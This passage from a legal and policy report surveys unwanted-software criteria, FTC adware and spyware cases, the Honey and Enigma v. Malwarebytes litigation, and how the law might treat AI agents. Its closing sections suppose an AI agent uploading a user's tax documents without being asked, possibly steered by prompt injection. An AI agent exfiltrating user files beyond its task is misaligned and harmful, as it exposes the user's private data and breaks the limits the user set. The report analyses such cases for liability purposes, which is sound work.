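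AppEsteem applies ACR-015 regardless of whether or how an app makes money. It calls this the "Keep your promises" requirement in *A decade of fighting UwS and helping clean monetizers thrive*. The promises can be explicit, such as how an app uses private data and what it installs, or implicit, such as dealing with vulnerabilities and preventing abuse.

AppEsteem already had a rule against making a computer less secure, ACR-087, which covers introducing exploitable flaws. It applies only to certification, so breaking it does not by itself put an app on the Deceptor list. Under ACR-015, AppEsteem can list an app whose maker has been honest with users but has failed to protect them from other people.

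Almost all software has flaws, so it is hard to decide how much protection is enough. ACR-015 does not set a deadline for fixing flaws or specify which controls a maker needs. The phrase "willfully disregard" suggests that an unpatched flaw is not a violation in itself, and that AppEsteem would look for neglect. The August reference includes notes for testers on each of the five requirements applied to the video player, but none on ACR-015.

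AppEsteem chose residential proxies as its first target. In July, AppEsteem's *Fair Warning* (2026) told operators that testing would begin in August and that the company would list offenders once the requirement took effect. It complained that irresponsible operators did not obtain informed consent or control what their customers did with the connections. In late August, AppEsteem's *Residential Proxies* (2026) reported that the company was still completing its test framework and notifying operators. The company planned to give antivirus companies the evidence needed to block the proxy software, and to tell businesses which services to avoid. By mid-November, AppEsteem had not announced any listing under ACR-015 on its blog, so no published decision showed how strictly it would interpret the requirement.

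Testing whether software keeps its promises is also harder than testing its installer. An analyst can check whether a notice appears during installation, but checking a claim to protect data may mean studying servers, business customers and responses to past flaws. AppEsteem has been working with AMTSO on a guideline for this. AMTSO (2026) reported on 4 September that its *Guidelines for Testing Application Promises* had been through public review and were in the final stages of member approval.

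### Google's expected behaviour and Malwarebytes' judgement

Google's *Unwanted Software Policy* covers much of the same ground as Microsoft's criteria, including clear notice and simple removal. Google's *Unwanted software* page for advertisers applies the policy's list of warning signs to software that advertisers' sites host or link to. The main difference from Microsoft's criteria is Google's general rule that software should behave as expected after installation. A program should not install more software or change system settings beyond what it originally offered, unless the user gives "explicit, informed direction."

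Google makes the same exception for programs that disable security protections. It excuses other behaviour, including redirecting network traffic and inserting advertisements, only when that behaviour is the program's stated purpose. A user's instruction can therefore justify a change that the maker never mentioned at installation, but only if the user understood what they were asking for.

Google is also stricter than Microsoft about removal. Uninstalling a program must undo its changes to other software, leave unrelated files alone and stop every part of it from running. Google considers a program deceptive if it behaves differently on a virtual machine, which analysts use to examine suspicious software safely.

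Malwarebytes, which sells security software, gives itself more discretion. Its *PUP Reconsideration Information* lists familiar criteria such as deceptive advertising, exaggerated scan results and difficult removal. It also counts "predominantly negative feedback or ratings from the user community" and includes a catch-all for programs that generally harm or diminish the user's experience. Malwarebytes can still flag a program that fits none of these criteria neatly if it finds the program's behaviour questionable. The company says "we use our judgment" and, like Microsoft, can change its criteria without notice.

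Malwarebytes defends this flexibility on the grounds that makers of unwanted software are often sophisticated businesses that change their products quickly, sometimes adding a few legitimate-looking features as cover. This is a fair answer to the Anti-Spyware Coalition's worry about loopholes, but the flexibility also leaves honest developers unable to tell in advance whether a product will pass. User ratings are also limited because people can only complain about what they notice. Malwarebytes does let users keep a program it has flagged, and developers can ask it to reconsider.

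### Where the criteria differ

The table compares the four companies' published criteria, which may be narrower than what their analysts consider in practice.

| Basis for judgement | Microsoft | AppEsteem | Google | Malwarebytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Prominent notice of what a program does and when it is active | Disclosure on screen, including how the app makes money | Main functions described in plain language at installation | No separate rule, but deceptive practices count |
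| Consent | Needed to install software, transmit user data or alter web pages | Informed consent, with risks explained, before lowering security | Approval of significant changes, or later direction from the user | No general rule, but opt-out bundling can count |
| Control | User can start, stop and withdraw authorisation | User can close or disable the app and stop any borrowing | Program must not prevent the user from controlling it | Unnecessary changes to settings count |
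| Removal | Clear removal through standard features | Standard removal without deception | Complete removal, with changes undone | Difficult removal counts |
| Monetisation | Rules on advertising, bundling and scare tactics | Every source of income disclosed | Inserted advertising only as a stated purpose | Intrusive advertising and aggressive selling count |
| Reputation | Warnings for unknown programs; other companies' detections | Minor; judges mainly by conduct | Minor; asks for a verified publisher | Negative user feedback counts |
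| Intent | Part of the general description of malware | Mentioned in some rules on deception | No separate test | No separate test |

Intent plays a small role in these criteria. ACR-014, AppEsteem's general rule against misleading people, refers to an "intent to deceive", and the company also objects to even an intention to change an app's behaviour when security products are present. Most of the other rules in the four sets concern what a program does or what its maker discloses. An analyst can see that a notice is missing but can rarely prove why. A program without a prominent notice breaks Microsoft's rules whether its maker left the notice out deliberately or forgot it.

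Microsoft, Google and Malwarebytes have no rule specifically for AI agents, and AppEsteem's requirements on installing and running software do not include one either. AppEsteem's guidance on AI covers apps written by AI tools. The company published that guidance after a customer submitted an app that disabled Defender and inserted malicious advertising into every browser. The customer blamed an AI coding tool. AMTSO has approved *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), which covers tests of products that protect agents and similar systems but does not set out when an agent is itself unwanted software.

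## What have regulators and courts held to be unlawful adware or spyware?

Microsoft and AppEsteem apply their own policies when they label a program "potentially unwanted" or add it to the Deceptor list, so a program can receive either designation without breaking any law. The United States has no federal statute specifically against adware or spyware, although Congress debated several in the 2000s. Regulators and users there have relied on general laws against misleading customers, interfering with other people's property and breaking into computers.

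The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has brought many of the main cases and settled most of them. A settlement binds the company that signs it and shows what the agency considers illegal, but the company normally does not admit wrongdoing, and no judge decides whether the agency was right. Courts have ruled on contested claims less often, and their rulings conflict, mainly over how much a person authorises by installing a program.

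### Deception and unfairness

The FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something material, meaning something likely to affect their choices. Leaving out a fact can be as misleading as a false statement. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Under either test, the FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead or harm anyone.

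The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2007) applies the deception and unfairness tests to DirectRevenue, a New York company that bundled pop-up adware with free games and screensavers. The FTC alleged that offering these programs without adequately disclosing the adware was deceptive, because the pop-ups and monitoring would have mattered to people deciding whether to download the programs. It also alleged that it was unfair to secretly install adware that people could not reasonably find or remove.

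The FTC also charged that failing to provide a reasonable means of removal was unfair in itself. On this theory, a company that properly disclosed its adware at installation could still break the law by making it nearly impossible to uninstall.

### From hijacked browsers to hidden bundles

The FTC filed its first spyware case in 2004, against Sanford Wallace and his companies Seismic Entertainment and Smartbot.Net. According to the FTC, Wallace exploited a flaw in Internet Explorer to install spyware that opened the CD tray, displayed a "FINAL WARNING!!" and urged the computer's owner to download a $30 anti-spyware program. In 2006 a federal court ordered Wallace and Smartbot.Net to give up $4,089,500. This was a default judgment, which a court can give when a defendant does not contest the case, so the court did not test the FTC's arguments. An advertising broker who had spread Wallace's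 spyware settled for $227,000.

Wallace's victims clearly had not consented, and neither had the victims of ERG Ventures, which the FTC accused of hiding a malicious program inside free screensavers and video files. ERG Ventures and its principals gave up $330,000 after infecting more than 15 million computers.

Zango, formerly 180solutions, had a better argument because it ran a large advertising business and some of its users had knowingly accepted the pop-ups. The FTC said Zango's adware had reached US consumers' computers more than 70 million times and shown more than 6.9 billion pop-ups. Its distributors often offered free programs without disclosing the adware, and some installed it through browser flaws. Zango also gave its files names resembling parts of Windows, supplied uninstallers that did not work and added code that secretly reinstalled the adware. In a November 2006 settlement,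 Zango agreed to give up $3 million, obtain express consent before installing anything, label its advertisements, provide a working way to remove the software and monitor its distributors.

DirectRevenue accepted similar terms in February 2007 and gave up $1.5 million. The FTC alleged that the company's separate uninstall tool required users to follow a ten-step procedure that included downloading more software and switching off their firewalls. The settlement also barred DirectRevenue from sending ads through copies installed before October 2005 unless those users opted in again. One commissioner, Jon Leibowitz, voted against the settlement because it apparently left the owners with more than $20 million from a business "based on deceit".

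Critics also doubted that the settlements would change much. Edelman and Howes (2006) reported to the FTC, in *Additional Comments on Improper Zango Practices*, new installations that they judged to breach Zango's proposed settlement, including some that involved a worm spreading through MySpace. Zango depended on outside distributors, so its promise to obtain consent did not guarantee that users would be asked.

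### Why a disclosure in the licence was not enough

Under the DirectRevenue order's definition of "express consent", the company must disclose the material terms clearly and prominently, before the user reaches any licence agreement and separately from it. The user must then start the installation by clicking a button or taking a similar action. Out-Law, a legal news service, noted that Zango's settlement also requires disclosure separate from the licence agreement.

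Sears is the clearest example of the problem, because its software did what the licence described. According to the FTC (2009), the retailer distributed a tracking program from April 2007 to January 2008 to customers who joined a market research group called My SHC Community. Sears paid them $10 and told them that the software would confidentially track their "online browsing". The FTC alleged that the program also monitored secure sessions on other companies' websites, recording shopping baskets, bank statements, prescription records and library borrowing, as well as the senders, recipients and subjects of web-based emails. It also alleged that the program tracked some activity unrelated to the internet.

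Sears had disclosed the extent of the tracking, but according to the Consumer Federation of America (2017), users had to read ten on-screen pages into a 54-page privacy statement at the end of a multi-step registration to find it. The law firm Hunton's *Sears Settles FTC Enforcement Action Regarding Consumer Tracking* notes that the FTC accepted that the program worked substantially as the agreement described. The FTC still considered it deceptive to leave this information out of the main offer, because it would have mattered to people deciding whether to join.

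Sears paid no money, but it had to stop collecting data from these customers and destroy the data it had. Before anyone installed any future tracking software from Sears, the company had to disclose, outside the licence, the types of data the software would collect. In 2018 the FTC narrowed the order to exclude programs that tracked only their own configuration, whether they were working, and how people used them.

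Under the resulting rule, an accurate licence does not cure a misleading offer. If a surprising fact would change a reasonable person's decision, the company has to disclose it where that person will see it. Sears settled, so no court tested the FTC's theory in that case, but experiments by Good and colleagues on licences and short summaries support it.

### Spying tools, a preinstalled program and an antivirus company

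The FTC's later cases involved software that one person bought to spy on another, and companies that people had reason to trust. CyberSpy sold RemoteSpy, a program that secretly recorded everything typed on a computer, and told buyers how to disguise it as a harmless email attachment. The FTC sued in 2008, alleging that it was unfair to sell software for covert installation on other people's computers. In the 2010 settlement, CyberSpy agreed to stop helping buyers disguise the program, to encrypt the data it transmitted, and to remove older versions already installed.

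SpyFone sold similar monitoring for phones. The FTC alleged in 2021 that it enabled stalkers to follow people's movements and messages, and that it failed to secure the data, which a hacker obtained. The settlement banned SpyFone and its chief executive, Scott Zuckerman, from the surveillance business and required them to delete the data and notify the owners of the monitored devices. Neither SpyFone nor CyberSpy paid any money.

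From 2014 Lenovo sold some laptop models with a preinstalled program called VisualDiscovery, made by Superfish, which showed pop-up advertisements for products similar to those a user was looking at. To do this, the program placed itself between the browser and every website, including encrypted ones. Superfish also protected the security certificates on every laptop with the same easily guessed password, so an attacker who cracked it could impersonate a bank. In the 2017 settlement Lenovo agreed to obtain affirmative consent before preinstalling such software and to run a security programme for 20 years. It paid $3.5 million to 32 states but nothing to the FTC.

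The FTC was concerned partly about what VisualDiscovery made possible. The software sent Superfish only a limited amount of data, but it had access to passwords and medical details, and Superfish could have collected more at any time. On this view, excessive access without informed consent can be unlawful before anyone misuses it.

Avast advertised its antivirus software as protecting people from online tracking. According to the FTC, it collected detailed browsing histories through that software and its browser extensions, then sold them to more than 100 companies through a subsidiary, Jumpshot. Avast paid $16.5 million in 2024 and accepted a ban on selling browsing data for advertising. Because Avast had promised protection from tracking, the deception charge was stronger than it would have been against an ordinary free game.

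### Two rulings on DirectRevenue

Illinois user Stephen Sotelo and the state of New York each sued DirectRevenue over the adware in the FTC's case. A court allowed Sotelo's suit to proceed, but New York lost completely.

In *Sotelo v. Directrevenue*, Judge Gettleman (2005) allowed claims for trespass to personal property, consumer fraud, negligence and computer tampering to proceed. Trespass to personal property means interfering with someone's belongings, and it normally requires some harm. Sotelo alleged that the adware slowed computers, used up their memory and bandwidth, and damaged other programs. DirectRevenue's co-defendants argued that users could close each pop-up. Gettleman considered this unrealistic because the alleged harm came from the number and frequency of the advertisements.

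Sotelo also alleged that DirectRevenue avoided showing people its licence. On computers with low security settings, the adware installed itself without showing one. Other users saw a garbled message about "the software", with a link they were never asked to open, or had to accept a "Consumer Policy Agreement" that did not exist. In *Downloading Software onto Home Computer May Be Trespass to Chattels*, Eric Goldman (2005) noted that most courts refused to enforce terms on a page that users did not need to see.

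Users' acceptance of the licence accounts for only a few of the installations in New York's failed case against DirectRevenue, although it is often given as the reason the state lost. In *People v Direct Revenue, LLC*, Judge Cahn (2008) considered 29 tests by state investigators. In seven, the investigator dealt with DirectRevenue directly and saw a box with a link to the licence and a choice of "Yes" or "No". Six clicked "Yes", while the seventh clicked "No" and nothing was installed. Cahn ruled that clicking "Yes" created a binding contract, whether or not the investigator had opened the link, and that this defeated the claims of deception and trespass.

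The other 22 tests involved distributors. DirectRevenue's adware was installed in 21 of them, and in 12 of those the investigator had not agreed to anything. The claims based on these tests still failed, because the distributors were independent contractors whose agreements with DirectRevenue required them to obtain consent. Cahn held that DirectRevenue did not become responsible for their misconduct just because its servers had helped complete the installations or because it knew in general terms that some distributors behaved badly.

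The stage of each case explains part of the difference. Gettleman was deciding whether Sotelo's allegations, if true, could support a claim, so he could not consider the distribution agreement that later helped DirectRevenue in New York. Cahn was deciding on evidence. That evidence also showed people clicking "Yes", whereas Sotelo said he had never agreed.

But Cahn's ruling also conflicts with the FTC's approach. The FTC had complained about inconspicuous links to DirectRevenue's licence, some of them in boxes that the operating system displayed, but Cahn accepted a link in a box as sufficient notice. He applied contract law, under which a person who had the chance to read the terms is bound by them, whereas the FTC considered what a reasonable person would have understood. On that question, the FTC's approach is better supported by evidence, since few people read licences.

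Government Technology reported that New York's investigation led to settlements in which Priceline, Travelocity and Cingular accepted responsibility for advertisements they had shown through adware. The state called the settlements the first of their kind.

### The Honey cases

Recent lawsuits over shopping extensions are closer to the problem of AI agents, because users install these extensions to act for them. Honey, which PayPal bought for $4 billion in 2020, searches for discount codes at online checkout. Critics say it also takes other people's commissions.

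A reviewer who recommends a laptop can earn a commission when a shopper buys it through the reviewer's link. The link leaves a code in the shopper's browser, and the shop usually pays whoever owns the most recent code. Online marketers allege that when a shopper responded to a pop-up from PayPal's Honey browser extension, Honey briefly opened a hidden tab and replaced the reviewer's code with PayPal's. They say it did this even when it offered no discount and the shopper only closed the pop-up. They also allege that Honey followed industry rules against such replacements only when it detected that an auditor was testing it.

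Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed the marketers' case over PayPal's Honey in November 2025. They had not shown that their contracts entitled them to the commissions, according to Bloomberg Government's *PayPal's Honey Sheds Influencers' Affiliate Link Hijacking Suit* (2025). They then presented contract terms and two test purchases made through the same reviewer's link. The reviewer received a commission for the purchase made without Honey, but not for the one made with it. In June 2026 Freeman allowed all seven of their claims to proceed. The allegations remain unproven, and the Performance Marketing Association's *Key Takeaways from Honey Browser Lawsuit Dismissal* gives late 2027 as a tentative trial date.

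PayPal argued that shoppers had authorised Honey's actions by installing it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California responded in its *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint* (2026) by distinguishing two kinds of claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. A claim of unauthorised access depends on whether the user let the software into the relevant part of the computer. The company's motives are irrelevant, and its failure to explain exactly how it would use a permission does not make the access unauthorised. The marketers' access claim could proceed only because they alleged that shoppers had never given Honey permission to modify the commission codes.

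A claim of unauthorised damage is different, because the user's permission must cover the damage itself. Someone who installs Honey to find coupons has plausibly not authorised it to destroy a reviewer's code. Freeman also accepted that overwriting the code counted as damage to data, and contrasted it with cases where people had lost control of private information but had not shown what that loss was worth.

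A federal court in New York had reached the opposite result in March 2026, in a case against the shopping extension RetailMeNot. It dismissed the computer fraud claims because shoppers had willingly downloaded the extension, granted it permissions and chosen to use it during the purchase. Freeman distinguished that case because the marketers suing PayPal had not alleged such consent at the moment of purchase. The distinction is convincing for shoppers who only closed Honey's pop-up, but less convincing for those who clicked to search for coupons. They may have known no more about the hidden tab than RetailMeNot's users knew about the replaced codes.

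Honey's users have had less success than the marketers. In *Campbell v. Honey Science*, British users claimed that Honey had tracked their browsing and misled them about finding the best discounts. Judge Casey Pitts dismissed the case for good on 15 June 2026. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026), he held that a privacy claim under California law required "highly offensive" conduct, and that tracking by an extension whose stated purpose was to monitor shopping looked more like routine commerce. The users had not specified what Honey collected or why it was sensitive.

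*Orrick Secures Dismissal of Class Action Against PayPal Over Subsidiary's Marketing Claims* (Black, 2026) reports that Pitts also refused to award the users Honey's commissions, because they did not correspond to anything the users had lost. Sotelo's and New York's claims to DirectRevenue's profits had failed for much the same reason. When a program's money comes from advertisers or shops, its users may struggle to recover it.

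Another group of consumers is still suing PayPal in *White*. PayPal tried to send their claims to private arbitration under terms that users had supposedly accepted. In February 2026 the court held that 10 of the 12 named plaintiffs were not bound. Eric Goldman's *If You Don't Keep Good Records, Don't Be Surprised* describes how some sign-up pages put the notice in small, pale grey text and called the terms "TOS", an abbreviation that a reasonable user at the time might not have understood. PayPal lacked adequate records of other pages. The court did not decide whether Honey had done anything wrong, but it examined what users saw much more closely than Cahn had.

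### California's spyware law and Europe's consent rule

Several US states passed spyware laws in the 2000s. California's Consumer Protection Against Computer Spyware Act, in force since 2005, prohibits causing software to be copied onto a consumer's computer and then using it to do such things as change the browser's home page, record keystrokes to collect personal information, make a removed program reinstall itself or disable antivirus software.

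Under California's law, the company must have acted knowingly, wilfully or with conscious avoidance of the facts. Many of the prohibitions, including those on changing the home page and collecting personal information, also require "intentionally deceptive" means. This covers intentionally making a false statement, or intentionally omitting important information or notice to deceive the consumer. A company that carelessly failed to disclose its tracking could therefore violate the FTC Act but not these California prohibitions.

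The Californian law exempts authorised users of a computer, such as its owner. But a company does not become an authorised user merely because someone accepted its licence agreement, so an adware maker cannot claim the exemption on that basis.

The European Union's rule depends far less on intent. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive requires anyone who stores information on a user's device, or gains access to information already there, to first give the user clear and comprehensive information and obtain consent. These requirements do not apply if the storage or access serves only to transmit a communication or is strictly necessary to provide an online service that the user has explicitly requested.

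Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive is best known for cookie notices, but the directive's introduction also mentions spyware. The article protects information on a user's device whether or not the information is personal, and the user does not have to show any injury. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held in *Planet49* that a pre-ticked box did not amount to consent. Critics have since applied the article to Anthropic's Claude Desktop app.

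### What a case about an agent would have to prove

The table shows what someone relying on each rule would need to prove if an agent uploaded a folder of tax documents to an unfamiliar address, as in the earlier example. Only the FTC can enforce the FTC Act, so the user would have to persuade the agency to act or rely on another law.

| Rule | What the case would have to prove | Likely difficulty |
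|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, deception | The maker's statements or omissions were likely to mislead reasonable users about something that mattered to their choice | The maker may not have known that the agent would do this |
| FTC Act, unfairness | The upload caused or was likely to cause substantial harm that users could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh | The maker may have warned users about broad permissions |
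| Trespass to personal property | Someone intentionally interfered with the computer without consent and caused harm | Copying files may leave the computer unharmed |
| CFAA, access | The agent entered a part of the computer that the user had not opened to it | The user may have granted access to every file |
| CFAA, damage | Someone sent a program or command and intentionally damaged data without permission | A copied file is still intact |
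| California's spyware law | The maker knowingly used the agent to collect personal information by intentionally deceptive means | A fault in the model is not intentional deception |
| ePrivacy Article 5(3) | A company stored or gained access to information on the device without consent, and this was not strictly necessary for the service requested | It may be unclear who gained access if an attacker directed the agent |

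If the maker designed the upload to collect data, most of these rules could apply. A licence term permitting "diagnostic collection" would not protect the maker from the FTC if it had presented the agent simply as a tool for organising files. In Europe, the maker would have to show that the user had consented to this collection, or that the agent could not do the requested task without it.

Laws that require intent are harder to apply to a fault in the model. If the agent deleted the tax documents instead of copying them, the user could easily show damage, but the CFAA's rule on sending a harmful program would also require proof that someone caused the damage intentionally. The FTC could instead argue that the maker's safety claims were misleading, or that releasing an agent with a known and preventable fault was unfair.

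When an attacker causes the upload through prompt injection, the attacker may be liable for computer fraud, but the user will rarely know who the attacker is. A claim against the maker would have to argue that the maker failed to protect the user. The Lenovo case provides some support for such a claim, since the FTC objected to software that exposed people to attackers even though Lenovo had not set out to help those attackers. But the FTC would have to show that the danger was substantial and that users could not reasonably have avoided it. A maker that offered a restricted mode would argue that users could have avoided the danger by using that mode.

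## Can a security company be sued for labelling a program unwanted?

Companies accused of making unwanted software have often sued the security companies that flagged their programs. A maker can lose many customers because of a warning or quarantine, and it may argue that the label is false or that blocking its program is unfair. In the United States, the outcome depends largely on whether the two companies compete and on which word the security company used to label the program.

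### What Section 230(c)(2) protects

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act is best known for protecting websites from liability for what their users post, but section 230(c)(2) also protects those who block material. Subparagraph (A) covers online services and users who voluntarily and in good faith restrict access to material they consider obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". Subparagraph (B) covers those who give others the technical means to restrict such material.

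Antivirus companies rely on subparagraph (B), because they supply a tool that their customers choose to run. Unlike (A), it does not mention good faith. It also applies to any material that the provider or the user considers objectionable, even if it is not objectionable by any outside standard.

Congress passed the law in 1996, mainly to protect children from pornography. In *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (2019), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, traced Section 230(c)(2) to a 1995 New York ruling, which made an online service that filtered some offensive posts responsible for those it missed. Congress wanted to remove this penalty and encourage tools for parents to use at home.

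Online services now seldom need Section 230(c)(2) because other parts of Section 230 protect them more cheaply. But Eric Goldman writes in *Terrible Ninth Circuit 230(c)(2) Ruling Will Make the Internet More Dangerous* that subparagraph (B) is still fundamental for security software.

### Zango v. Kaspersky

The adware company Zango sued Kaspersky's US distributor in 2007. It alleged that Kaspersky's software disabled Zango's toolbar, kept warning people who had already decided to keep Zango's programs, and blocked new downloads even after the user clicked "Allow". Zango said that McAfee, Norton and Webroot let their customers ignore such warnings.

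The Ninth Circuit ruled for Kaspersky in *Zango Inc v. Kaspersky Lab Inc* (2009). The law's definitions include filtering software if it gives multiple users access to a server, and Kaspersky's customers connected to its update servers. The court therefore rejected Zango's argument that Congress meant to protect services that carry content, not companies that sell filters. The court did not think it mattered whether users could override the block, because they had chosen Kaspersky's product and could replace it with a less restrictive one.

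The court did not decide whether Zango's software was "objectionable" or whether subparagraph (B) contains an unstated requirement of good faith, because Zango raised both arguments too late. Even some of Kaspersky's supporters, including the Anti-Spyware Coalition and McAfee, had argued that the immunity should cover only blocking done in good faith.

Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but warned that a company could abuse the immunity to block competitors, or to block material "merely at its malicious whim". He imagined a browser that secretly removed search results favourable to its maker's competitors. Users can switch to another product only if they know about the blocking, and Kaspersky had conceded that the immunity applied even if the software gave users no warning and no way to override the block.

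### The exception for rivals

Fisher's concern became central to a dispute between two security companies. Enigma Software sells SpyHunter, which detects malware, and RegHunter, a privacy and clean-up tool. It had competed with Malwarebytes since 2008, and for eight years neither company flagged the other's products. On 5 October 2016 Malwarebytes adopted broader criteria for potentially unwanted programs (PUPs), including negative user feedback. Its products then began quarantining SpyHunter and RegHunter as PUPs and "threats".

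Malwarebytes said that Enigma's programs were scareware, which makes harmless files and browser cookies look alarming to convince people that their computers have problems. Enigma alleged that Malwarebytes was retaliating over an earlier lawsuit. Enigma had sued Bleeping Computer, a review site that it said earned commissions by steering readers to Malwarebytes, and had demanded evidence from Malwarebytes for that case.

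Enigma sued Malwarebytes on 7 October 2016. In December, Enigma released an installer that disabled Malwarebytes' products, and Malwarebytes responded by blocking Enigma's websites as "malicious".

Judge Edward Davila, of the federal district court in northern California, dismissed the case in 2017. He read *Zango* as allowing a security company to block anything it considered objectionable, whatever its reasons. The Ninth Circuit reversed the dismissal in 2019 by two votes to one. The majority held that *Zango* had settled who could claim the immunity, but not what they could block or why. Congress had listed a competitive internet market among the law's aims, so the majority concluded that the immunity did not cover blocking driven by "anticompetitive animus".

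The majority rejected Enigma's argument that only sexual or violent material could be objectionable. It thought spam, malware and adware could fairly fall under the law, but it did not define the limits of "otherwise objectionable".

Judge Johnnie Rawlinson dissented because the law makes no exception for competitors. She argued that courts had no authority to narrow the immunity, even if Congress had written it too broadly. Her reading fits the text better, particularly as Congress required good faith in subparagraph (A) but not in (B). The majority had a stronger argument from the law's purpose, since an immunity meant to give users control would otherwise protect a company that deceived its own users about a rival. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2020.

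A software maker that does not compete with the security company cannot easily use this exception. Malwarebytes had also labelled a driver updater, a program that looks for newer device drivers, as a PUP. The updater's maker was PC Drivers Headquarters, later renamed Asurvio. In 2020 the district court ruled for Malwarebytes in *Asurvio v. Malwarebytes* because the two companies were not competitors, so the immunity still applied.

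### Which labels can be false?

After losing its immunity in the Enigma case, Malwarebytes argued that its labels were only opinions. Enigma's main claim was false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal law. Such a claim requires a false or misleading statement of fact in commercial advertising that deceives a substantial part of its audience, is likely to influence purchases and injures the company that sues.

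In August 2021, Davila dismissed the case again, this time because he considered the labels opinions (*Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint*, Northern District of California, 2021). In the part of his reasoning quoted in a Malwarebytes statement, he wrote that users knew why Malwarebytes might consider a program potentially unwanted, because the company had published its criteria, and that they could choose whether to leave the program in quarantine.

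The Ninth Circuit reversed the district judge again in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (2023), also by two votes to one. The majority held that "malicious" and "threat" could be false statements of fact, but that "potentially unwanted program" was too vague to be one.

The majority's distinction depended on context. People use "malicious" loosely in ordinary speech, but they buy security software to identify malware. A reasonable customer could therefore take "malicious" or "threat" to mean that the company had found malware. Enigma said that its customers had asked why Malwarebytes was detecting its products as malware. When Malwarebytes' software flagged a program as a threat or PUP, it also treated the program as malware by default.

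The majority considered "malware" definite enough to test in court. In its view, the word implies that someone created the software to gain unauthorised access to a computer "for some nefarious purpose". It compared the labels with an earlier case about a guide to nutritional supplements. The guide's star ratings were opinions, even though they drew on 18 criteria, but its medal was a factual claim because manufacturers earned it by meeting two conditions that anyone could check.

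Judge Patrick Bumatay, dissenting, thought all three labels were more like the star ratings. He noted that a US government glossary had at least 20 definitions of "threat", and that Malwarebytes' user guide warned that some threats were not malicious. Malwarebytes had also called only Enigma's websites "malicious", not its programs. The majority had listed adware as a form of malware, but users often accept adware in exchange for a free program, and people disagree about whether its purpose is nefarious.

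Bumatay was right about adware, since security companies disagree on how to classify it. But his argument is weaker for a program that steals passwords. Even if some cases are borderline, calling a harmless program "malicious" can still be plainly false. Rebecca Tushnet (2023) writes in *The fact/opinion divide* that courts in false advertising cases generally seem more willing to treat a company's criticism of a rival as a testable claim than its praise of itself.

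The majority's definition of malware could also cause problems for security companies because it depends on the creator's intent, which plays little part in their own criteria. A company could apply those criteria correctly and still face a claim that its label was false because the creator meant no harm.

### The 2024 ruling

The 2023 decision meant only that Enigma's allegations, if true, could support its claims, so Malwarebytes asked Judge Davila to dismiss the case on other grounds. Tushnet (2024) reports in *Is a free trial version "commercial speech"?* that Malwarebytes made two arguments. The first was that it had disclosed what it meant by "threat" and "malicious", so reasonable consumers would not think it was calling Enigma's programs malware. The second was that these labels followed from the PUP classification, which the Ninth Circuit had already ruled out as a basis for the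 claim.

In June 2024, Judge Davila of the Northern District of California refused to dismiss Enigma's case against Malwarebytes (*Order Denying Defendant’s Renewed Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint*). Goldman quotes his reasons in *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law*. Davila called it a "close question" whether a label inside a security product could be advertising. He allowed the claim because Malwarebytes allegedly used a free trial to win paying customers and displayed the labels beside buttons such as "Upgrade Now". Enigma also said it had received hundreds of complaints, some from people who thought Malwarebytes had identified Enigma's products as malware.

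Goldman objects that customers still see the same labels after they have paid, when there is no sale left to promote. The same warning would then count as advertising only during the free trial. Davila's reasoning could also make every detection in a free trial an advertisement, although companies that do not compete with Malwarebytes might be unable to sue under the Lanham Act.

By then the lawsuit was almost eight years old, and no court had decided whether Enigma's programs were scareware or whether the labels were false.

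### Protecting users and protecting rivals

Eric Goldman, who helped file a brief supporting Malwarebytes in the Supreme Court, argues in *The 9th Circuit Keeps Trying to Ruin Cybersecurity* that this delay endangers users. A security company that expects years of litigation, he says, will tend to approve doubtful programs, especially if their makers can claim to be competitors. The security company ESET (2020) told the Supreme Court that the 2019 ruling would deter companies from developing strong blocking tools and replace consumer choice with litigation.

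The case partly supports this concern. A maker can defeat the immunity at the first stage of a lawsuit by plausibly alleging an anticompetitive motive, because the judge must assume its allegations are true. Malwarebytes could not end the case at that point with its evidence of scare tactics, however good that evidence was. The Northern District of California noted in 2021 that Enigma had also announced sending "several Cease and Desist letters" to other security companies that classified SpyHunter as a threat.

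A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc*, criticises both the majority's approach and Bumatay's in the 2023 decision. It warns that the majority's approach could make companies too cautious about borderline threats and expose them to defamation claims. It also warns that Bumatay's approach, by treating automated classifications as protected opinion, could help extend free-speech rights to the output of chatbots and other AI systems.

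The judges who favoured Enigma worried that a security company could abuse its users' trust. A security product can delete or disable almost any program, and most customers rely on its classifications. The Ninth Circuit reasoned in 2019 that users would not expect their security software to block valuable material in order to suppress competition. Enigma alleged that Malwarebytes quarantined its programs again whenever users tried to restore them. If that is true, the market offered users little protection, because many would have blamed Enigma or given up.

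Complete immunity would leave a company in Enigma's position with almost no legal remedy, even if it could prove that a rival had blocked its software dishonestly. Without any immunity, every adware maker could threaten an expensive lawsuit. The Ninth Circuit's compromise is reasonable in principle, but it leaves honest security companies paying for years of litigation before anyone examines their evidence. The effect on detection that Goldman and ESET predict is plausible, but they don't present it as a measured result.

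### Labelling an AI agent

Suppose a security company flags an AI agent that has uploaded a user's tax documents without being asked, and the agent's maker sues in California. If the security company has no agent of its own, then under *Zango* and *Asurvio* a court would probably dismiss the case early, whichever label the company used. The court would have to accept that an agent can be "objectionable" material. It would have reason to, because Zango's programs were also software that people had installed themselves, and the immunity depends mainly on what the security company considers objectionable.

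The immunity can also defeat a false advertising claim, because the Ninth Circuit held in 2019 that such claims do not normally fall within the law's exception for intellectual property. But the immunity protects companies for supplying blocking tools, and a press release calling the agent malicious does not restrict anyone's access to it. The security company would probably need another defence for the press release, such as showing that the statement was true.

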